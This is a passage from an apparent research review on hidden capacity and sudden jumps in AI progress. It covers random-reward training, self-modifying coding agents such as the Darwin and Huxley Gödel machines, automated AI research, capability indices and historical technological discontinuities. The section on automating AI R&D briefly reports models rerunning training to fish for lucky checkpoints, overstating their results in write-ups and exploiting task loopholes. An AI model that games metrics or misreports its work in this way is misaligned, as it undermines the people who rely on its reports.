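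Random rewards contain no information about which answers are right, so the improvement must come from the model or from the training rule. Shao and colleagues point to the rule, which limits how much a single update can raise a token's probability, for instance by a fifth of its current value. A token with a probability of 90% can reach 100% without hitting that limit, while one with 1% can rise only to 1.2%. Training therefore tends to favor whatever the model already writes most often. Qwen often reasoned by writing computer code, and its answers were more likely to be correct when it did.

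*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) suggests that Qwen models improve with random rewards because of data contamination, meaning that the test problems were already in the training text. According to the review *Checking the Checkers* (2026), Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of each one, while a comparable Llama model could reconstruct 3.8%. On newly generated arithmetic problems, which Qwen cannot have seen, correct rewards produced steady improvement and random ones did not. With correct rewards, the model also outperformed the best of 16 attempts by its base version. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that meaningless rewards shift the model toward recalling stored answers.

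Contamination probably explains much of the gain on MATH-500, especially since the gains from random rewards largely disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer test. But it does not explain everything, because *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that Llama also benefits from meaningless rewards, though only on two of the tasks tested. *Checking the Checkers* describes another proposal, that strong models of any family improve because the bias in the training rule is too small to matter, but leaves the question open.

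Changing the prompt can raise a model's score almost as much as training it with random rewards. In a follow-up, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, the same team found an irrelevant prompt that raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 19.4 points over the default prompt, without any training. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) also notes how sensitive this model is to the format of its instructions. In such a case, training has mostly brought out an ability the model already had but did not express, or its memory of the answers. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu reasonably ask that a model claimed to reason better at least outscore the base model given a few examples in its prompt, which requires no training.

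The gains from correct rewards remain despite these issues. R1 solved 75% of the AIME 2025 problems, which appeared after its training, while V3 solved 22%.

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) treats random-reward training as a way to measure how much a model's performance can improve without information about which answers are right. When two starting models were trained on identical answers with random rewards, one changed more than the other, so the difference had to come from the models themselves. However, the measurement would need problems the models haven't seen, or it might count memorized answers as dormant ability.

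### Models that trained longer and adapted worse

A base model with better scores can be a worse starting point for later training. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found an example in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*. They used OLMo-1B, an earlier open model with about one billion parameters, because its developers had published versions from many points in its pretraining. The base model kept improving up to 3 trillion tokens. But after fine-tuning to follow instructions, the version trained on 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3% lower than the one trained on 2.3 trillion, and about the same as one trained on 1.5 trillion.

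To find out why, Springer and colleagues added random noise of a fixed size to the parameters of much smaller models. The longer a model had trained, the more the same noise damaged its predictions. Fine-tuning also changes the parameters, and with a fixed step size it did more damage to models with longer pretraining. Early in pretraining, the base model improves faster than this sensitivity grows. Later the sensitivity grows faster, and further pretraining makes the fine-tuned model worse. Smaller steps limit the damage but also limit how much the model can learn.

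Varying the parameters also distinguished the two skull networks when their outputs matched. In language models, it can reveal growing fragility that the base model's scores don't show, because those scores only go up.

The loss was small, and models with 7 billion parameters did not show it when trained on up to 3 trillion tokens, possibly because they had received less text per parameter. OLMo-1B had received about 3,000 tokens per parameter, far above the efficient ratio of roughly 20 and seven times as many as a 7-billion-parameter model trained on the same amount of text. Springer and colleagues did not test reinforcement learning, which may well do less damage. In Bansal's experiments, supervised fine-tuning lowered scores on six general tests by 4 to 8 points on average, while reinforcement learning left them almost unchanged.

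### What early training predicts

For reinforcement learning, the 2026 results so far favor longer pretraining. Shen and colleagues ran 36 combinations of pretraining and reinforcement learning on their chess models and described each run by a straight line:

$$R(C) = R_{\text{ref}} + B\,(\log_{10} C - \log_{10} C_{\text{ref}}).$$

Here $R$ is the share of puzzles solved in one attempt, $C$ is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, and $R_{\text{ref}}$ is the score at a chosen amount of compute, $C_{\text{ref}}$. The slope $B$ is the gain in $R$ from each tenfold increase in compute. Judging models by their current scores would undervalue a model that starts low but has a large $B$.

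Both numbers were fairly predictable. The lower a model's error in predicting human moves after pretraining, the higher its score after reinforcement learning, with a correlation of −0.99 at the largest amount of compute. The error predicted scores before reinforcement learning less well. The slope rose with the logarithm of the number of pretraining tokens (a correlation of 0.84) and depended less on model size. Shen and colleagues found the same pattern in a one-billion-parameter language model that they trained on up to 200 billion tokens, mostly mathematical text.

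This does not contradict Springer and colleagues. The mathematical model was trained on at most 200 tokens per parameter, far below the level at which OLMo-1B began to adapt worse. The straight line is also only a local approximation. It fails when a model's score nears the maximum on the test, and nobody knows whether the slope would keep rising with several trillion tokens.

The kind of text matters as well as the amount. Bansal and colleagues compared two ways of preparing their model for harder mathematics problems. Making the model four times as large raised its score before reinforcement learning but did not increase the gain from reinforcement learning. Keeping the original size and adding 10 billion tokens of text rich in mathematics and reasoning produced a substantially larger gain. This fits the Countdown result, where a little suitable text changed how Llama responded to training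 without changing its size. It also fits earlier work described in *Primitives and Paths* (2026), in which reinforcement learning mostly concentrated on patterns learned in pretraining, so changing the pretraining text changed which patterns were amplified.

Bansal and colleagues also found that base models with a higher pass@k generally had a higher pass@k after reinforcement learning. This does not show that a higher initial pass@k predicts a larger gain, because a model that starts ahead can finish ahead without improving more than other models.

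*What Will Post-Training Fix?* (2026) predicts final accuracy and the gain in accuracy separately, problem by problem. For two base models, the signals available before training captured 54% and 58% of the predictable variation in final accuracy, but only 30% and 24% for the gain. The base model's own success rate on a problem correlated weakly with the gain (0.19 and 0.29). One of the best signals was whether a larger model from the same family could solve the problem (0.52 and 0.45), but a developer can't use this signal when training its largest model.

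## Coding agents whose scores do not predict how far they can improve

A language model can also do better without further training if someone improves the program around it. That program controls what the model sees, which tools it can use and how often it may try again. On the ARC puzzle benchmark, the official program discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move and eventually dropped older moves. MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) reports that keeping the reasoning and condensing the old moves raised the model's score from 13.3% to 38.3%.

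A coding agent is a language model plus a program that lets it read, write and run code. That program is itself code, so the agent can edit it. Here, self-modification means only editing that program, while the model's parameters stay fixed.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described a "Gödel machine", a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite will help. Such proofs are out of reach for real software, so Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced them with tests. Their system started from one simple agent and kept an archive of its variants. Each round had four steps:

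1. The system picked a parent from the archive, favoring agents with high benchmark scores and few children.
2. The parent read the logs of its own tests, proposed a new feature and wrote it into a copy of its code.
3. The system tested this child on 10 programming tasks, and on more if it did well.
4. The child joined the archive if it ran and could still edit code.

After 80 rounds over about two weeks, the best agent solved 50% of a sample from SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, up from 20%. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Among other changes, the agents had given themselves more precise editing tools and had started making several attempts at a problem and letting a model choose the best.

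Zhang and colleagues explicitly assume that an agent with a better coding score should also be better at improving itself, because improving a coding agent is a coding task. Their results give some reason to doubt this, since two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored lower than their parents. A search that always built on the highest-scoring agent so far would probably have abandoned that lineage.

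### Judging an agent by its descendants

Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, tested the assumption directly. They define an agent's potential through its clade, the biologist Julian Huxley's term for an ancestor and all its descendants. The potential is the score one can expect from the best agent in the clade when the search ends:

$$\text{CMP}_\pi(T,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{a' \in C(T_B,\,a)} U(a')\right].$$

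CMP stands for "clade metaproductivity". $T$ is the current family tree, and $\pi$ is the set of rules the search follows. $T_B$ is the tree at the end of the budget if the search modifies agent $a$ next, $C(T_B, a)$ is the clade of $a$ in that tree, and $U$ is the share of tasks an agent solves. This form assumes that the search correctly identifies its best agent at the end. Wang and colleagues prove that a search with perfect knowledge of CMP could make the same choices as a Gödel machine, provided that proofs use none of the budget and only the final agent's score matters.

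Nobody knows the future tree, so the Huxley-Gödel Machine estimates potential from the tests run so far:

$$\widehat{\text{CMP}}(a) = \frac{\text{tasks solved by all agents in the clade of } a}{\text{tasks attempted by all agents in the clade of } a}.$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a search has produced two agents, A and B, with these descendants:

| Agent | Parent | Solved / attempted | Score |
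|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 12 / 20 | 60% |
| A1 | A | 11 / 20 | 55% |
| A2 | A | 10 / 20 | 50% |
| B | – | 9 / 20 | 45% |
| B1 | B | 12 / 20 | 60% |
| B2 | B | 4 / 10 | 40% |
| B3 | B1 | 30 / 40 | 75% |

A has the better score, but its best descendant reaches only 55%, while B's reaches 75%. The estimate is 33 out of 60, or 55%, for A and 55 out of 90, or 61%, for B. A plain average of the four scores in B's clade would also be 55%, but B's estimate is higher because the search gives more tests to agents that do well, so B3 counts for more.

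The search draws a random number for each agent from a range around its estimate, then modifies the agent with the highest draw, which may not be the one with the highest estimate. The range is wider for clades with few tests, which keeps the search from abandoning them too early.

### How weakly scores predicted potential

After each search ended, Wang and colleagues found the best score among each agent's descendants, excluding the agent itself. They measured how well this score correlated with the number the search had used to choose parents. For the Darwin machine and SICA, an earlier system that always modifies its best agent so far, that number is the agent's own score.

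| Method | SWE-bench, weighted | SWE-bench, unweighted | Polyglot, weighted | Polyglot, unweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SICA (own score) | 0.444 | 0.444 | 0.274 | 0.274 |
| Darwin (own score) | 0.285 | 0.406 | 0.383 | 0.357 |
| Huxley (descendants' results) | 0.778 | 0.512 | 0.626 | 0.873 |

The weighted figures count predictions based on more tests more heavily. An agent's own score accounted for only about 8% to 20% of the variation in its descendants' best results. The Huxley estimate did better in every column, though its unweighted lead on SWE-bench was small.

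Choosing parents this way also led to slightly better agents. All three methods started from the same agent and had 800 tests to spend:

| Method | SWE-bench sample | Processor hours | Polyglot sample | Processor hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 40.0% | – | 20.3% | – |
| SICA | 50.0% | did not finish | 25.4% | 572 |
| Darwin | 53.3% | 1,231 | 27.1% | 2,385 |
| Huxley | 56.7% | 517 | 30.5% | 347 |

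Each sample has about 60 tasks, so the Huxley machine's lead over the Darwin machine is two tasks on each benchmark, which could easily be chance. The time saving is much larger, but some of it comes from better scheduling, which is unrelated to predicting potential. The Huxley machine starts a new job whenever a processor is free.

### How far to trust the correlations

This is the nearest thing so far to a direct measurement of hidden evolvability in an AI system. It has several weaknesses.

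The Huxley estimate uses descendants' results to predict descendants' results. To limit this overlap, Wang and colleagues left out the agent's own tests and the whole branch that contains its best descendant. In the invented tree, this leaves only A2 for A and only B2 for B. The estimates become 50% and 40%, which puts A and B in the wrong order. The correction is therefore demanding, and it is impressive that the correlations remain. It also leaves very little data, and none for an agent with only one child, so the formula gives that agent no value.

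The trees are small. The Huxley machine adds an agent only when the number of tests so far, raised to the power 0.6, has reached the number of agents, so 800 tests allow about 55 agents. Those agents have 54 parent-child links, so at most 27 of them can have two or more children. SICA's tree on SWE-bench must have been even smaller, because SICA tests every agent on all 60 tasks and broke down after 360 tests, or about six agents. A correlation of 0.444 among so few agents is compatible with almost any true value.

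The data points also depend on one another. B3 is the best descendant of both B and B1, so a single lucky agent can raise the measured potential of all its ancestors. The search also affects the outcome it predicts, because it gives promising clades more children. The best of ten children will usually beat the best of two, even if all of them are equally good on average.

Each method's correlation comes from the tree that method grew. A fairer comparison would test both predictors on the same agents from one tree, but Wang and colleagues do not report this comparison.

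Noise in the scores might explain the weak correlation between score and potential, since an agent with a true success rate of 50% will often score 30% or 70% on 10 tests. If noise were the main cause, giving more weight to well-tested agents should strengthen the correlation. For the Darwin machine, this raised the correlation slightly on Polyglot, from 0.357 to 0.383, but lowered it on SWE-bench, from 0.406 to 0.285. It seems fairly safe to conclude that an agent's score is a poor guide to its potential, but the exact size of the correlations means little.

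The method also can't test an agent in advance, because the estimate adds nothing to the agent's own score until the agent has descendants. In this way it resembles the citrate replays more than the comparison of the two skull networks, which only required varying a few weights. Descendants are cheap when they are only edited programs, though, and Wang and colleagues spent about $5,000 on all of these experiments. They suggest extending the method to a model's parameters, where each descendant could cost far more.

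### Equal scores of zero

The Darwin machine assumes that an agent that gets better at its task also gets better at editing its own program. This makes sense only when the task is coding, and not when it is, for example, reviewing research papers. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) therefore splits each agent into a part that does the task and a part that writes new versions of the agent, and lets the agent edit both.

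The researchers first ran this system on two tasks: predicting whether conferences would accept research papers, and designing rewards that teach a simulated robot to walk. From each of five runs, they picked the agent whose descendants had improved on it the most, giving less weight to improvements that took many generations. They then gave these agents a new task, grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems, and compared them with the starting agent.

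The starting agent and the experienced agents all scored zero on the new job. After 50 rounds of modification, the best descendant of the starting agent typically still scored zero, while the best descendant of the experienced agents typically scored 0.63. The part of the agent that writes new versions stayed fixed during these rounds, so the comparison measures how good that part already was. It accounted for nearly all of the difference, since moving only that part to the new job gave a gain of 0.62, while moving only the part that does the task gave 0.10. In earlier rounds, the experienced agents had added a record of how each version scored and a memory of what had worked.

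This closely matches the case of two designs with equal scores and unequal prospects, and both received the same releasing change. But the agents were less alike than their scores of zero suggest. The starting agent scored zero because it did not give its grades in the required format, and a more forgiving test might have revealed some ability. The advantage was also mostly a head start. When Zhang and colleagues let both kinds of agent modify every part of themselves for 200 rounds, the agents finished at 0.64 and 0.61, too close to tell apart.

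The success of an agent's descendants did not always carry over to a new job. Zhang and colleagues adapted the Darwin machine by hand to the first two jobs, then used the same method to choose agents from its runs. These agents made almost no progress at grading. Their earlier gains had depended on instructions that people wrote for the first two jobs.

### The same agent under a different search

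*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the Huxley machine's way of choosing parents but changes what a parent sees before it edits itself. The Huxley machine shows the parent one failed attempt. The Mendel version can also show it two of its own attempts at different tasks, or its own attempt alongside one by an agent from another lineage. Both versions started from the same agent and had 200 tests, enough for 24 new agents.

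| Benchmark sample | Starting agent | Huxley | Mendel |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | 68.3% | 73.3% | 78.3% |
| Polyglot | 50.8% | 77.9% | 93.2% |

The difference is only three tasks on SWE-bench but nine on Polyglot. Liu and colleagues could do only a few repeat runs, so another run might give a different gap. If the result holds, the starting agent's potential did not depend on its code alone. The definition of CMP allows for this because it includes the rules of the search. A low estimate may just mean that the search was bad at finding improvements.

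Changing the language model can also reveal differences between programs. With the small Qwen model used during the SWE-bench search, the starting program and the Huxley program were five points apart. When Liu and colleagues replaced that model with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the gap grew to 25 points because the starting program's score fell to 45.0%, while the Huxley program's fell only from 73.3% to 70.0%. The evolved program was less fragile when the model changed, but the new model did not release any hidden capacity in it.

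The Darwin machine is a better example. When Zhang and colleagues replaced an older Claude model with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the evolved program's score rose from 50% to 59.5%, while the starting program's score stayed at around 20%. However, the two programs already had very different scores before the switch, so the difference between them was not hidden.

### Signs that the gains level off

Progress could in theory accelerate if an agent that improves itself also becomes better at improving itself, but Zhang and colleagues say their results do not establish this. In the grading task, the agents scored just over 0.6 after 200 rounds, below the 0.67 of a grader designed by people. Starting from that grader, the system reached 0.70. On the full grading benchmark, the score rose from 56.1% to 60.1%.

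The Huxley machine's largest run used all 500 SWE-bench tasks and ten times as many tests as the comparison above. It raised the agent's score from 53.2% to 61.4%, the highest on the public leaderboard among agents built on GPT-5 mini. The gain was half as large as on the small sample, where the starting agent was weaker.

A fixed language model probably limits what any program around it can do, but a plateau does not prove that a search has reached that limit. With the same Qwen model and budget, the Huxley machine reached 77.9% on Polyglot and the Mendel version reached 93.2%, so the Huxley score was well below what the model allowed, though it might have seemed close to the limit. Improved programs can also overfit. On a harder set of software problems, the Huxley agent from the Polyglot search did slightly worse than the starting agent (13.3% against 16.7%), while the Mendel agent did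 better than both (26.7%).

### Whether AI can find releasing changes by itself

The changes that released hidden capacity in machine learning have mostly been new architectures and training methods, which are harder to invent than a better file editor. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how the research group Epoch AI tested whether AI systems can invent one. Epoch gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 a strong training method for language models and asked each for a better one. The standard for comparison was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a technique from early 2026 in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen SDPO. Each had 3,000 hours of graphics-chip time and no internet access.

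On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but its method made training much slower, and adjusting for this lowers the figure to 15%. Even that gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5's method did not improve performance. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until random variation produced a better score, and Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Their write-ups made the results look better and more original than they were, so people would have to check every such claim.

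Newer models, which had probably learned about SDPO in training, still did not match it. GPT-6 Astra came closest by rebuilding part of the method. Fable 5.1 had the right idea and tried to rebuild it too, but gave up after several early experiments went badly, much as human researchers have often done. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a different weakness in agents working on open research questions. They gave up their most ambitious goals within a day and never fundamentally changed their approach after that.

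The Epoch test covers one method in one area, and AI does better when the goal is clear and each trial requires few resources. In *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming*, three models tried to beat the fastest known method for training a small image network to 94% accuracy. Fable 5 did best, but it also stood out for exploiting loopholes in the task. AI can also carry out known training methods. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*, GPT-5.6 Sol ran another model's post-training by itself from fairly vague instructions.

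Research can speed up a great deal even if AI invents no methods. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes a study of Anthropic by METR, which evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It thought AI's research work probably caused most of the increase, and it saw no strong diminishing returns. This is consistent with the plateaus above because Anthropic also trains new models, while the self-modifying agents had to keep the old one.

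The number of ideas tested may matter more than their originality in this kind of search. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026) describes a system that tests in parallel hundreds of AI-generated ideas for training language models. The parts that let reinforcement learning networks gain from depth had all existed for years before anyone combined them. A system that tries hundreds of combinations could find such a combination without an explanation of why it works, and sooner than safety planners expect.

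## What the cases share, where they differ, and how often sudden jumps occur

The eight cases give quite different answers to the four questions.

| Case | Already in place | What released it | How abrupt | Would a test have shown it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bacteria on citrate | Silent transporter in all 12 populations; helpful earlier mutations in one | Gene duplication, then more mutations | Weak for months, then ten times cloudier within days | Replays showed better odds, but only after thousands of tries |
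| Fish fins, gene circuits, metabolisms | Machinery that could do more than it was doing | One mutation, a new input or a new food | One generation in the fish | Yes, by disturbing the system |
| Simulated circuits and image networks | Wiring a few changes away from other useful outputs | A new goal | Often one generation | Yes, by varying one part at a time |
| Primate brains | Neurons that stay small as brains grow | More food, later probably culture | Slow for neurons, fast for technology | For neuron numbers, yes; for technology, no |
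| Neural networks and compute | Backpropagation, working by 1989 | Faster chips, more data, better training | About four years of progress in one contest | Partly, by training several sizes |
| Deep reinforcement learning | Every part, in separate systems | Combining the parts and adding layers | 50-fold or more on some tasks | Partly; one maze needed 64 layers |
| Reasoning training | Habits such as checking, in some base models | Reinforcement learning on checkable problems | 15.6% to 77.9% on one contest in one training run | Partly, by counting the habits |
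| Coding agents | Programs with better prospects than their scores suggested | Rounds of self-editing | Gradual, over dozens of rounds | Only by producing descendants |

The zebrafish needed only one change, but the bacteria, the reinforcement learning agents and LeCun's 1989 network each needed several, some of which did little or no good alone. If a large gain requires a particular four of 20 candidate changes, testing them one at a time would miss it, and there are 4,845 possible sets of four to test.

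Most of the gains built up over a longer period than the headline numbers suggest. Bacteria that used citrate weakly survived as a minority for months, and neural networks could read handwriting two decades before one won the ImageNet competition.

The gains were also mostly narrow, with human technology the clear exception. Reasoning training raised R1-Zero's mathematics scores but not its general knowledge, and the deep agents learned only to control simulated robots. Narrow jumps can also add up to smooth progress on a broad measure, unless many tests jump at once. For example, if an index averages 40 tests and a different test jumps from 20% to 80% each month, the index rises by a steady 1.5 points a month.

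### The missing denominator

People wrote about most of these cases because they had noticed a large gain. The cases can show that hidden capacity exists and how it is released, but not how common it is, because a design that never received the right change looks the same as one with no hidden capacity.

A few of the studies did count failures. Only 17 of 3,212 replays produced citrate users, and 187 of 500 random metabolisms could live on six or more foods besides glucose. The first figure applies to one trait in one species, and the second includes capacity that may never be used.

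The nearest thing to a count for machine learning comes from Gundlach and colleagues, who found that two of the seven changes they measured became more valuable with scale. But their sample leaves out the ideas that researchers abandoned. A broader count has to come from the history of technology.

### Jumps in the history of technology

*Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020), by the research group AI Impacts, covers 38 trends, from ship size to chess ratings. Twenty of them had at least one jump worth more than 10 years of progress, and 15 had at least one worth more than 100 years.

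Many of those jumps came in patchy data, where the earlier trend is hard to determine. Twelve trends had a jump of over 100 years that clearly broke with a well-defined earlier trend. Ten events caused all of these jumps, including the first transatlantic telegraph, nuclear weapons and an Egyptian pyramid.

Of the 38 trends AI Impacts studied, 12 (32%) contained a large, clear jump. That share is an upper limit for similar trends, because AI Impacts looked mainly at trends that seemed likely to contain a jump. Even in these, large, clear jumps occurred only about once per thousand years in each trend, though they accounted for 14% of the total progress in an average trend.

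How many years of progress a jump represents depends on the shape assumed for the earlier trend. The steamship *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of a linear or exponential trend, but only 11 to 13 years ahead of a faster-than-exponential curve, which better fits the earlier growth of Royal Navy ships.

The kind of trend made a large difference:

| Kind of trend | Trends | With a jump of over 10 years | With a jump of over 100 years |
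|---|---|---|---|
| Features of products, such as the height of buildings | 16 | 13 | 11 |
| Physical quantities, such as the temperature at which superconductors work | 8 | 4 | 3 |
| Overall performance of products, such as cotton cleaned per worker | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Others | 8 | 1 | 1 |

This fits Christiano's view that progress is steadier on whatever people are trying to improve. Every owner of a cotton gin wants more clean cotton, but height is rarely what people want most from a building. Six performance trends are too few to show whether he is right, though, and the 16 trends in the first row include several versions of building height.

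Thresholds explain some of the largest jumps. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes how ships held the speed record for crossing the Atlantic until 1919. Plane speeds were rising much more quickly than ship speeds, but planes could not fly far enough to compete. The Wright brothers' first plane, in 1903, had a top speed of about 30 miles an hour, which the fastest liners averaged by 1909. If it had been able to cross the ocean, it would have been only six years ahead of the trend. By the time planes could make the crossing, they were about four times as fast as the best liner.

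Planes had hidden capacity in this contest but lacked the range to use it. Anyone who tracked their speed and range separately could have predicted the jump. Grace makes the same point about long-range missiles, which have to travel extremely fast to cross an ocean at all.

Other jumps depended more on what people wanted. A German gun of the First World War fired shells 25 miles high, when the previous record was around one mile. The gun was inaccurate and its shells carried little explosive, so engineers may have been able to build one years earlier without anyone thinking it worthwhile.

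A jump may also be a sign of faster progress to come. Fifteen of the 38 trends had a sharp change in growth rate, and in 14 of these, at least one such change came with a discontinuity. Grace warns that this quick observation needs checking.

Neither of the two AI trends in the survey had a jump that put it ten years ahead of its earlier trend. Chess programs improved so smoothly that a 2008 program stands out for being only four years ahead. The 2012 ImageNet winner was also well under ten years ahead.

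In *A prior for technological discontinuities*, Sempere tried to avoid a sample biased toward jumps by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list. Twelve seemed to have had a big discontinuity. Sempere guessed that a third of these would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, which gives 4 in 50, or 8%. Sempere judged mostly from encyclopedia entries, so the figure is rough, but a rate well below 32% is plausible for an ordinary technology. For AI, Sempere raised the estimate to about 30% without a formal method, partly because GPT-3 might have been a discontinuity. Commenters replied that GPT-3 had followed a known scaling law.

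One reader objected to the whole exercise because a smooth curve drawn later by a historian does not help people who were taken by surprise. A few specialists may have watched the number rise steadily for years while everyone else was unaware of it. Likewise, an AI scaling law can hold perfectly while a government learns of a new ability only when a company releases it.

### Broad measures of AI in late 2026

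The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one scale. In September 2026, Epoch AI fitted one straight line to record-setting models without reasoning training and another to those with it. The first line rises 6 points a year and the second 14. The second line begins in September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models. It starts about 5 points above the first line, which equals roughly nine months of progress at the first line's rate.

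So reasoning training appears as a small jump and a large increase in slope. By September 2026, the newer line was about 20 points above where the older one would have been, with 5 points from the initial jump and 15 from the steeper slope.

Even the jump would have been hard to recognize when it happened. One of the first two reasoning models, o1-mini, scored 136.6, which was within Epoch's 90% prediction range of about 127 to 138 for the next model on the old trend line. The full version of o1 scored 142.7 three months later, clearly above the range.

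Reasoning training may not be the only cause of the speed-up, because developers also began using much more compute to run their models at about the same time. The timing is also uncertain. Epoch AI's earlier analysis, *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, put the index's turning point in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning model came out.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight curves on four measures. On three of them, including the index, a jump followed by a slope two to three times steeper gave the best predictions overall. Several smoothly accelerating curves also did well, so the data can't rule out a gradual speed-up. These three measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a program can check answers and reinforcement learning works best. The fourth measure, which allows models only five attempts to submit working code and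 no outside tools, showed no acceleration. But it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a change could have gone unnoticed.

METR's time horizons were among the three measures that sped up. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. In a November 2026 report on the abilities that matter most for AI research, METR gives horizons of up to 27 hours for public models and a doubling time of about 3.6 months, or about tenfold growth each year.

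At that rate, AI Impacts' definition of a discontinuity is of little use. A jump equal to ten years of progress would require horizons to grow ten-billion-fold in one release. The survey would not have counted a jump equal to one year of progress, even though it would take a model from one day's work to two weeks' work in one release.

The newest models may be ahead of the trend again. The September line predicts a record of 168 for mid-November 2026, with a 90% range of about 164 to 174. Epoch AI's November 11 newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*, gives Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 174. Changes to the scale could explain part of the gap, since the newsletter gives GPT-6 Astra 169 but Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives it 166. Lee also found uneven progress, with GPT-6 Astra setting a record in mathematics but trailing Claude Fable 5.1 in software.

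High scores on the index also don't guarantee useful work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch's work. None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

### How far biology carries over

Unlike evolution, engineers can look ahead and make several changes at once. A lineage of bacteria has to acquire its mutations one after another and survive at every step. Engineers can also copy from other fields, as reinforcement learning researchers did when they took residual connections from image networks. In Lenski's laboratory, the eleven other populations could not copy the mutations of the twelfth. Engineers can also train a design at several sizes and fit a curve to the results, while natural selection acts only on organisms that exist.

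The biological cases are a better guide to how sudden gains happen in AI than to when they happen. A missing part can hold back a neural network as it can a bacterium, but we can't use a fifteen-year wait in a flask of bacteria to estimate how long an AI laboratory would take. If every laboratory copies the same architecture, fewer people explore the alternatives.

Spiro (2026), in *Universal statistical signatures of evolution in artificial intelligence architectures*, argues that both processes nonetheless follow the same statistical laws. The main evidence is 935 ablations from 161 papers. An ablation removes or changes one part of a network to measure the effect on performance, much as a mutation alters a gene. In the 568 cases where researchers removed a whole part, performance fell in 68%, barely changed in 19% and improved in 13%. As with mutations, a few changes had very large effects,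 and these were mostly harmful. The biggest difference is that only 1% to 6% of mutations are beneficial in the organisms Spiro used for comparison. Spiro attributes the higher figure in AI to deliberate search.

Some of the biological data in the comparison are artificial. Data on individual mutations exist for only two of the biological cases, a virus and a gene from *E. coli*. Spiro generated samples from published summaries for the rest, including fruit flies and yeast, the two closest matches in shape.

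The match might also have nothing to do with evolution. Removing random parts from an airliner would probably also be mostly harmful and occasionally disastrous, and deliberate errors in software produce a similar pattern. Spiro accepts that modularity alone could explain the pattern, but points to other parallels, such as 14 features that were each invented at least three times by different groups. Spiro acknowledges that those groups read each other's papers, so the inventions may not be independent.

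The 13% figure has another problem. Spiro collected 140 of the ablations by hand, all of them removals, and none improved performance. A language model extracted the rest from papers, and about 17% of the removals in that set must have improved performance for the overall figure to be 13%. Spiro says the hand-collected set missed substitutions that improve performance, but that can't explain why the removals in the two sets differ. The language model may have counted some higher scores as improvements on metrics where lower is better.

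Even a perfect match would reveal little about hidden capacity, because an ablation usually tests one change to a finished design at one size. Hidden capacity often appears only when several things change together or the design gets much larger.

### Whether a much better method is waiting

Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, rejects an argument he associates with Christiano. The argument is that AI is now so profitable that if a far more powerful method existed, somebody would probably have found it already.

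Byrnes believes that large language models will never lead to superintelligence, meaning AI that learns and solves problems much better than people in essentially every field. Byrnes thinks a different method will lead to it, one that resembles the learning algorithm of the brain's cortex. We know such an algorithm is possible because the cortex has one, but nobody yet knows how it works. Byrnes guesses that it could reach human level with a thousandth of the compute that developers used for language models in 2022. Going from the first impressive results to superintelligence might take no more than two years and 30 person-years of research.

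A jump is expected because the two kinds of system learn differently. Language models imitate human text, so they become useful early. A brain-like system would have to learn from scratch, as DeepMind's AlphaZero did when it learned board games by playing against itself. Until it was nearly as capable as a person, language models would beat it at almost everything, and it would attract little money or attention. Its progress would be hidden by language models, much as the progress of planes was once hidden by fast liners.

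Byrnes concedes that such breakthroughs are rare in technologies with huge potential profits, but lists a few that could have come much earlier, such as wheels on suitcases. Byrnes also cites the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859 that was then still unproved despite a million-dollar prize. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, November 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge has since proved it with Anthropic's model Claude. So a highly prized idea did stay hidden for 167 years. But a language model helped to find it, which weakens Byrnes's view that such models will be only ordinary research tools in the search for a new method.

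Spiro's list of repeated inventions gives some support to Christiano's view, because it suggests that several groups tend to find a good idea once the field is ready for it. However, the list necessarily leaves out good ideas that nobody has found.

Christiano also argues that progress would be gradual because developers could make up for AI's weaknesses with the same strengths that would later take it past human level, such as speed, size and easy copying. Byrnes replies that progress would be gradual only if some obstacle were slow to remove, and can't see what that obstacle would be. Judging by the history of machine learning, it could be the work of getting parts to function together. LSTMs became competitive at 7 billion parameters only after researchers changed their internal connections and surrounded them with parts from newer designs. Byrnes could answer that most such work will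 happen while the new method still seems irrelevant, so it would not make the later jump any smaller.

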